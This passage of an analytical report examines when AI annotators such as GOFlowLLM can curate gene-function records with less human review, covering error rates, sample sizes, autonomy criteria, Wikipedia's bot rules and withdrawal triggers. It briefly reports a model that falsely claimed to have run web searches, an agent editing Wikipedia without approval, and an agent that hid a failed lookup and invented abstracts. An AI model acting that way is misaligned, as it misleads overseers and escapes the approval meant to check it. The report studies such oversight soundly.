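Suppose that a second model catches 80% of GOFlowLLM's errors and a curator then catches 60% of the rest. If the second model is equally good at spotting every kind of error, 19 of the 238 papers that GOFlowLLM got wrong still get through, an error rate of 1.2%. If instead both models make the same mistake in half of those papers, such as misreading a confusing assay, the second model catches 80% of the errors in the other half only, and 57 papers get through, an error rate of 3.6%. Curators might also check drafts less carefully if they knew that another model had already approved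 them.

Rogic and colleagues' results suggest that different methods are likely to share some errors. GPT-4o's mistakes often resembled those of human curators, because both came from typing errors and inconsistent names in the source. The model also failed more often on experiments where a simple text-matching program had missed the correct strain (25.6%) than on those where the program had found it (20.2%). Some records are therefore somewhat harder for both methods, but the difference is small enough that a second method could still catch many of the errors. Two language models trained on similar text may share more errors than a language model and a text-matching program do.

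The checkers described earlier had mixed results. GPT-4 missed errors in its own LitSumm summaries, and nearly all the claims that Affinage's judge flagged were false alarms. The two models that checked Starling's gene-disease links disagreed so widely that at least one was badly wrong about the error rate. But in the calcium study, the models' disagreement with the published table exposed real errors.

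A second model is therefore more useful for deciding which drafts need a careful human reading than for confirming that the rest are correct. To estimate how many errors the models share, curators would have to check a random sample of the drafts on which both models agreed.

### Review by the paper's authors

Authors can catch errors that quotations don't reveal, including omissions and mistakes about results given only in a supplement. Each author also has only one paper to check, so fatigue is less of a problem than for a curator with hundreds of drafts.

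*microPublication Biology*, a journal of brief research reports, already combines the knowledge of authors and curators. Authors name the species and types of data when they submit an article, and software then highlights the genes and gene variants it recognises. Wood and colleagues report that database curators check these matches before publication, when they can still easily ask the author what an ambiguous name refers to.

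Naming a gene is much simpler than choosing a GO term. An author who sees "inhibition of translation" beside a result about reduced protein may accept the term without knowing that GO also requires evidence about the messenger RNA. It would be sensible to ask authors whether the draft has the right genes and whether it leaves anything out, and to have a curator check the GO term.

### Could curators lose the skill to judge?

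If curators mostly approve drafts, they get less practice at curating from scratch, which is how they learned to recognise a bad draft. Parasuraman and colleagues listed loss of skill among the possible drawbacks of automation. Experienced curators might become slower to notice a misread experiment, and new curators might never learn to curate without a draft.

The evidence that using machine suggestions reduces curators' expertise is weak. Wood and colleagues call for a careful transition to prevent "the loss of critical institutional knowledge", but they give no data, and a database can also lose knowledge because its staff leave. The DRAGON-AI evaluation and the library's experience in 2007 suggest that expertise affects how people handle machine suggestions. Neither provides data on the same people over time, so they can't show that using the suggestions reduces expertise.

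Reviewing drafts could even improve some of a curator's skills. A curator who approves drafts sees several times as many papers as one who writes annotations, and a wider range of terms and experiments. If she also sees the model's reasoning and has to explain her corrections, she may learn the guidelines faster. But she would get less practice at reading a whole paper and deciding what matters in it, the skill she needs to notice an omission.

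Databases will need that skill for a long time, even if software does most of the routine work. The National Library of Medicine now indexes MEDLINE automatically, but curators still review about a third of the records, and Giustini and colleagues note that the system can't learn a new subject heading without human curation.

To guard against skill loss, curators could annotate some papers from scratch. If reviewing a draft takes seven and a half minutes and curating by hand takes 30, doing every tenth paper by hand raises the time for ten papers from 75 minutes to about 98. The same papers could serve as the blind sample for double curation. If the database's staff kept the results for several years, they could compare each curator's unaided accuracy before and after the switch to drafts, which would be much better evidence of skill loss than anything available now.

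## Criteria for giving an AI annotator more tasks and more autonomy

An AI annotator can be reliable on one kind of record and unreliable on another, so the staff who run a database have to decide task by task whether a curator still needs to check every record. Their decision depends on how often the annotator is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch, how much harm a published error does and how long a review takes.

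### When a review is worth the time

Let *p* be the chance that a draft is wrong, *r* the share of errors that review catches, *L* the loss from a published error and *c* the cost of a review, with *L* and *c* both in minutes of work. A review prevents an error with probability *p* × *r*, so on average it saves *p* × *r* × *L*. It pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

For GOFlowLLM, the microRNA tool, a review takes about 7.5 minutes, and 13.3% of the sampled papers had a wrong term. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, review saves time overall when a published error wastes more than 7.5 ÷ (0.133 × 0.9), or about 63 minutes, on average. Some errors waste no time because nobody uses the record, while others lead a biologist to study the wrong gene for weeks. If one error in 40 wasted a 40-hour week and the rest wasted none, the average loss would be an hour, and review would save about as much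 time as it takes.

The threshold rises quickly as the tool improves. The first three rows below use the error rates from GOFlowLLM's sample of 60 papers, and the last is hypothetical.

| Drafts | Error rate | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing by inhibition of translation | 50% | 17 minutes |
| All GOFlowLLM drafts | 13.3% | 63 minutes |
| Silencing by messenger RNA destabilisation | 7.1% | about 2 hours |
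| A much better tool | 1% | about 14 hours |

At an error rate of 1%, reviewing every draft makes sense only if at least about one in three published errors would waste a week of someone's time.

Curators can also choose how thoroughly to review drafts. Suppose a two-minute skim catches half of the errors and a 7.5-minute review catches 90%. If 13.3% of drafts are wrong, the skim saves time overall once a missed error would waste more than 30 minutes. The full review takes another 5.5 minutes and catches another 40% of all errors, so the extra review saves time only once a missed error would waste more than about 103 minutes.

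The rule leaves out several things, including the delay while correct drafts wait in the same queue as wrong ones. Whatever users lose during that wait should be added to *c* on the right-hand side. The loss is small if curators would reach the backlog in a month, but it could outweigh everything else if they would never reach it.

The loss *L* also depends on where the record goes. An error that other databases copy, or that software extends to related genes, causes a far greater loss than one on a single labelled web page. GO and RNAcentral can therefore both be right to treat the same GOFlowLLM annotation differently. Users also bear most of the loss, while the database pays for the review. A database that counted only the time its own staff spend on corrections would review too little.

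Besides catching errors, reviewers sometimes add a finding that the draft missed, and their decisions are the main source of data on *p*. If curators stopped reviewing a task because its error rate was 1%, they would no longer know whether it was still 1%. They would need to keep checking a sample of records even when the rule no longer justifies reviewing every one.

Because *L* is hard to measure, the rule is more useful for ranking tasks than for setting an exact cutoff. Curators with limited time gain most by reviewing the drafts with the highest *p* × *r* × *L* ÷ *c*.

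### How much testing a claim of accuracy needs

The error rate is uncertain too. Curators found the right term in 52 of GOFlowLLM's 60 papers, but another 60 would probably have given a slightly different score. The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of the range of true rates compatible with a sample. Its limits are

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

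where *q* is the share correct in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *q* at 52/60, the interval runs from 76% to 93%. The 63-minute threshold could therefore really be anywhere from about 35 minutes to two hours.

The results for each term, which Green and colleagues report separately, are less certain still.

| Term chosen by GOFlowLLM | Correct | 95% interval |
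|---|---|---|
| General term for silencing | 8 of 8 | 68% to 100% |
| Silencing by messenger RNA destabilisation | 39 of 42 | 81% to 98% |
| Silencing by inhibition of translation | 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |

A database could reasonably apply different rules to these terms. Drafts that say "inhibition of translation" need a full reading, while those that say "destabilisation" might qualify for lighter review after a larger test. The general term has a perfect score but the weakest evidence, because a tool that was wrong a quarter of the time would still get eight in a row right about one time in ten.

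To show that the error rate is below 1%, curators need a much larger sample. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* records would be 0.99 to the power *n*. That chance first drops below 5% at 299 records, so curators must check 299 records and find no errors to rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The table gives the figures for other limits, assuming one paper per record and half an hour to read each paper properly.

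| Error rate to rule out | Papers needed with no errors | Papers needed with one error | Reading time with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 15 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 150 hours |

A tool can meet the 1% standard and still fail a test that requires 299 records without an error. One that is wrong in 1 of every 200 records, half the allowed rate, would pass only 22% of the time. To give such a tool a fair chance, the database would have to use a larger sample and allow a few errors.

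These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors in annotations from the same paper are not. If the tool misreads an assay, it may get every annotation from that paper wrong. Curators should therefore sample whole papers and count a paper as wrong if any of its annotations is wrong.

The result also applies only to papers like those in the sample. GOFlowLLM's batch consisted of open-access papers that each named exactly one microRNA, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how the tool handles papers that name several.

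Few databases need to require an error rate below 1%. In the 2005 test, 6% of the annotations by GO's own curators were wrong. Checking that an AI annotator meets a limit near that level takes a fifth as much reading as checking that it meets a 1% limit.

### Nine criteria

The evidence in the earlier sections suggests nine criteria that a task should meet before the AI annotator does it without a person approving each record. GOFlowLLM meets some of them. A low error rate isn't sufficient, because an accurate tool can change, and a rare error may be impossible to trace or undo.

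| Criterion | What the database should require | GOFlowLLM so far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow written task | instructions that different curators apply in the same way | a flowchart with three possible terms |
| Checkable evidence | a passage or figure to compare with each record | verbatim passages, adequate in 56 of 60 papers |
| Accuracy within the curators' range | a test that curators take too | 87% on 60 papers, with no curators taking the same test |
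| Known failure types | a list of common errors and a check for each | mostly misread qRT-PCR results |
| Abstention when unsure | a route for passing doubtful cases to a curator | can decline a paper, but must answer each question yes or no |
| Reversible writes | records that staff can withdraw in bulk | a separate, labelled dataset |
| A named person responsible | someone who answers for errors and can stop the tool | for the host database to appoint |
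| Continuing audit samples | random checks for as long as the tool runs | one sample of 60 papers |
| Retesting after changes | a new test for each new model | an open model that changes only when the team replaces it |

The written instructions are the first criterion because the others depend on them. When two reviewers checked papers on brain organoids for Romanov and colleagues, they agreed on 87% of the items about morphology and cell lineage but only 50% of those about function. Seven of the 23 criteria they applied accounted for two-thirds of their disagreements. A model's accuracy on those seven would depend mostly on which reviewer graded it. Curators with a task like that should rewrite their guidelines before they test any software.

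Some kinds of data are better suited than others to an AI annotator's first tasks. Wood and colleagues report promising early results for physical interactions between molecules, locations within the cell, and chemical reactions, because papers describe these in fairly uniform ways. They had found no published examples of AI reliably extracting complex biological processes or chains of cause and effect.

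Getting a model to abstain is difficult because models tend to carry on with unsuitable material. One of the ten organoid papers was a concept paper and therefore unsuitable for the checklist, but only Claude Opus 4.7 pointed this out unprompted. The software around the model can force it to abstain, for example by running it five times and sending any answer on which the runs disagree to a curator. In the organoid test, such answers were much less reliable. When two of the five runs differed from the majority, the majority answer matched the reviewers' only 55% of the time.

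Combining five different models worked better than running one model five times, and raised agreement with the reviewers from 89% to 93%. Repeated runs of a single model can all make the same mistake. Even so, 93% isn't high enough to publish the answers without further testing.

Retesting matters because a newer model can be worse at a particular job. Romanov and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Pro was very good at searching the web and writing its own prompts. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, consistently skipped the searches but typically claimed to have done them. It was 32.5 percentage points less accurate with its own prompt than with the expert's, while GPT-5.5 lost about five points.

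A provider can change a chat product's hidden instructions or document processing without renaming the model. A database should therefore use a fixed version where it can, and retest after any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the curation guidelines. Replacing a model is now technically easy, and the effort goes into testing whether the new model works with the existing tools and prompts. Wood and colleagues explain that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a team keep both when it changes models.

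### How Wikidata and Wikipedia approve bots

Volunteer projects have handled a similar problem for years. Wikidata is the structured database that supports Wikipedia, and programs called bots make most of its edits. Since late 2012, bot operators have needed permission for nearly every automated task.

In *Approving Automation*, Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues (2019) studied how Wikidata approves bot tasks. The bot's operator posts a description of the task, the data sources and a link to the code, and often has to make 50 to 250 test edits. Other members then discuss whether Wikidata needs the task and whether the bot does it properly. If the task later changes substantially, the operator has to apply again.

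The community approved 600 of the 681 requests that Farda-Sarbas and colleagues analysed, with an average of five people taking part in each decision. Requests failed mainly because the operator hadn't specified the task well enough or because members couldn't agree on the technical design, which supports putting written instructions first.

The trials are too small to prove high accuracy. A bot that made no mistakes in 50 test edits could still have an error rate of up to 5.8%, at 95% confidence, and one that made none in 250 could have a rate of up to 1.2%. The trials are useful for exposing gross faults before a bot makes thousands of edits.

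An approval process also restrains only the operators who apply. An earlier study cited by Farda-Sarbas and colleagues found that unidentified bots had made more than a million edits previously taken to be human. Curated databases have an advantage because they can limit write access to approved accounts.

The English Wikipedia's bot policy sets out a similar system with more detailed rules. A Bot Approvals Group considers each task and usually authorises a short, supervised trial. During the trial, the bot must work slowly enough for people to check its edits. The operator must review the trial edits and repair any damage the bot does, during the trial or afterwards. Small improvements need no new approval, but completely new tasks usually do.

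The rule most relevant to curation is that bots may not normally make context-dependent edits, such as spelling corrections, without supervision, because programmers can't foresee every case in which an edit would be wrong. Operators can get an exception if they show that no false positives will arise, or if the community agrees to let the task run unsupervised. For instance, the community may accept a certain false positive rate in advance for bots that undo vandalism.

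Choosing a GO term from an experiment depends far more on context than correcting a spelling mistake does. By Wikipedia's standard, this task would need supervision unless the database's community had agreed on a tolerable error rate. Publishing that rate for each task would be a useful practice to copy, so that users could decide whether it was low enough for their purposes.

Wikipedia has been much less willing to accept language models. Its volunteer editors adopted a policy on 20 March 2026 against using them to generate or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had only prohibited using them to create whole articles from scratch. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* describes an exception that lets editors ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing,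 as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

The change followed an incident with the AI agent TomWikiAssist, which wrote several articles and edited others. Gizmodo reports that editors blocked it for running as an unapproved bot. The agent claimed in a blog post that its edits were accurate and had citations, and that it had chosen the articles itself. Even if the edits were accurate, when an operator skips approval, the community has no agreed task to judge them against and no trial to learn from.

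The same community therefore lets software revert vandalism without supervision but doesn't let it write articles. This fits the criteria above, because reverting an edit is a narrow task whose result anyone can see and undo, whereas checking a generated article means reading its sources. In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (June 2026), Jimmy Wales ruled out direct editing by AI but thought agents could do something like triage, alerting editors to news they would otherwise miss.

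Written policies of this kind would help curated databases too. Wood and colleagues recommend that curators develop shared best-practice guidelines. They point out that existing standards for describing AI models, such as the DOME guidelines, need additional criteria for curation. These criteria should cover whether people can trace and understand an AI tool's decisions, whether the tool follows the curation guidelines, and whether it demonstrably improves the records.

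### What experienced users of coding agents do

Programmers have already had to decide how closely to supervise agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the agent that GO's curators tried in their workshop. Users must approve each action by default. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

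Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is an encouraging sign that an AI annotator could abstain when it is unsure, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

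The study supports moving from approval of each step to monitoring, but it has limited relevance to curation. Anthropic sells the product studied, and the data come from late 2025 and early 2026. The people who reached 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, since those who disliked the tool would have stopped using it. The study also measured what users did but did not show that experienced users caught more errors.

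More importantly, programmers often find out quickly that something is wrong because the program crashes or fails a test, but a false annotation causes no such failure. Interruption also requires someone to watch the work, and nobody watches a batch of 7,000 papers that runs over a weekend. The equivalent for that kind of work is to audit a sample and stop the next batch if the audit finds problems.

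In a separate analysis of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. It used Claude to make that judgement and couldn't see what happened downstream. Adding an incorrect record to a database would probably count as reversible, since staff can delete it. But once another database has copied the record, deleting the original doesn't correct the copy.

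### One task, from drafts to audited release

In microRNA curation, a good candidate for more autonomy is recording that a microRNA silences a particular gene, while a curator determines the mechanism. Most of the wrong terms GOFlowLLM chose were too specific, so the general term would usually have been correct. The plan below is hypothetical, and its records would go into a labelled tier because GO requires review of any annotation with an experimental evidence code.

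The team first writes the instructions and has two curators apply them independently to about 30 papers. If the curators often disagree about which genes count as targets, the team revises the instructions. The team also sets the highest error rate it will accept, here 5% of papers.

The tool then drafts records, and curators approve each one. They log every correction, and planted errors show how many mistakes the curators miss. Wood and colleagues suggest also recording whether each accepted record is new or was already in the database. A tool that mostly reproduces existing records could look accurate while adding little. The team builds its list of failure types during this stage.

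Next, the team stops changing the models and prompt and tests them on new papers. It runs several models on each paper and sends any disagreement to a curator, so only the unanimous records need testing. Experts check these by reading 181 papers in full. If they find errors in the records for no more than four papers, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% about 70% of the time.

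GOFlowLLM would probably fail this test today. It identified the right set of target genes in 95% of the new papers, so errors in the targets alone would use up the whole error allowance. Sending disagreements between models to a curator might bring the error rate in the remaining records under the limit, but this would need to be tested.

If the tool passes, the team publishes its unanimous records with a label, starting with a small batch that curators can check quickly. From then on, curators read 30 randomly chosen papers a month without seeing the tool's answers, and then compare. If the tool made errors on three or more papers, the team suspends the arrangement until someone finds the cause. With a true error rate of 2%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about one month in 50. If the rate rose to 10%, the check would trigger one in 59% of months, so the team would probably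 notice within two months.

A tool that succeeded on this task would still have to pass a separate test before it was allowed to choose the mechanism as well, just as a Wikipedia bot usually needs separate approval for completely new work.

### When to withdraw autonomy

The team should agree on the reasons for stopping the tool before it starts, when nobody yet has results to defend.

| What staff find | What they do |
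|---|---|
| Three or more papers with errors in a monthly sample | approve every draft again, and recheck records published since the last good sample |
| An invented reference, quotation or abstract | stop the tool at once, even for a single case |
| A failed lookup after which the agent kept working | stop it and withdraw the records from that session |
| A write outside the permitted dataset | cancel the tool's access |
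| A sudden change in how many papers it annotates or which terms it uses | pause it and read a sample |
| A new model, prompt, tool or guideline | accept drafts only, until it passes a new test |
| A missed audit, or no one responsible for the tool | accept drafts only, until someone takes charge |

Invented text and failed lookups need immediate action because they can easily go unnoticed. In Carbon and colleagues' workshop, the agent didn't tell users that a lookup had failed or that it had filled in the missing abstracts itself. A fault like that can affect every record in a session, and a monthly sample might not include any of those records.

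Wikipedia's bot policy similarly requires operators to shut down bots with administrator rights at the first sign of incorrect behaviour, because these bots can do much more damage than others. Wikipedia also withdraws a bot's permission if neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years. A database could use a much shorter period, because unreviewed records accumulate quickly.

Any curator should be able to stop the tool. Someone who didn't build it should decide when to restart it, because the developers, who know most about any fault, also have the strongest reason to consider it fixed. Staff can withdraw autonomy for one task only, unless the fault, such as a failing lookup service, affects every task.

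### Does testing use up the time it saves?

The main objection to these criteria is that they require so much work from curators, whom the tools are meant to help. To demonstrate an error rate below 1%, curators would have to read 299 papers, which would take about 150 hours. Reviewing all 1,785 papers with GOFlowLLM annotations would take 149 to 298 hours, so for a batch of that size, proving that review is unnecessary could take as long as the review itself.

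The 5% limit in the example takes less curator time. Suppose the models disagree on a fifth of the 1,785 papers and curators spend 7.5 minutes on each of those. Curators also read 181 papers for the test and another 90 for three months of audits, at half an hour each.

| | First batch | Second batch, same tool |
|---|---|---|
| Review of papers on which the models disagree | 45 hours | 45 hours |
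| Test | 90 hours | none |
| Audits | 45 hours | 45 hours |
| Total | 180 hours | 90 hours |
| Review of every draft instead | 223 hours | 223 hours |

The first batch saves only about a fifth of the time, and the hours spent writing instructions could easily cancel that saving. A second batch would save 60%, but there may not be one, because GOFlowLLM's 6,996 papers were a backlog that had built up over years and new papers arrive much more slowly. Papers that name several microRNAs would count as a new task and need another test.

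New models make the problem worse because each one needs testing. Repeating the full test twice a year would take the team 180 hours a year.

Teams can reduce the time this takes by reusing the test papers. Once experts have settled the answers for 181 papers, a program can compare a new model's records with those answers, and curators need to read only the papers where the two differ. If the new model differed on 15%, curators would have about 27 papers to read, which would take about 14 hours. The team should replace some of the papers each time, because developers gradually adjust their prompts to a test they know, and later models may have seen the answers in training.

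Wood and colleagues call for common benchmark datasets, and several databases that annotate the same kind of experiment could share one set of test papers. Each would still need a small test on its own literature. The team can also keep the old model if it works well enough. An open model on the database's own computers can run unchanged for years, although someone would still have to check whether the literature had changed.

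When curators estimate the work needed to evaluate an AI annotator, they should leave out the checking they would do anyway. While they still approve each draft, their corrections show how often the tool is wrong, apart from the errors they miss. A team can use those records to decide whether to start a formal test, which is clearly not worthwhile if curators have corrected 20 of the last 100 drafts.

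Testing therefore takes a fixed amount of time for each task, while the time saved grows with the number of papers. At 7.5 minutes saved per paper, it takes about 720 papers to make up for a 90-hour test, not counting time spent on audits. Large, uniform tasks can reach that number. Many of GO's nearly 40,000 terms apply to only a handful of papers a year, and for those it will usually take less time to keep approving every draft.
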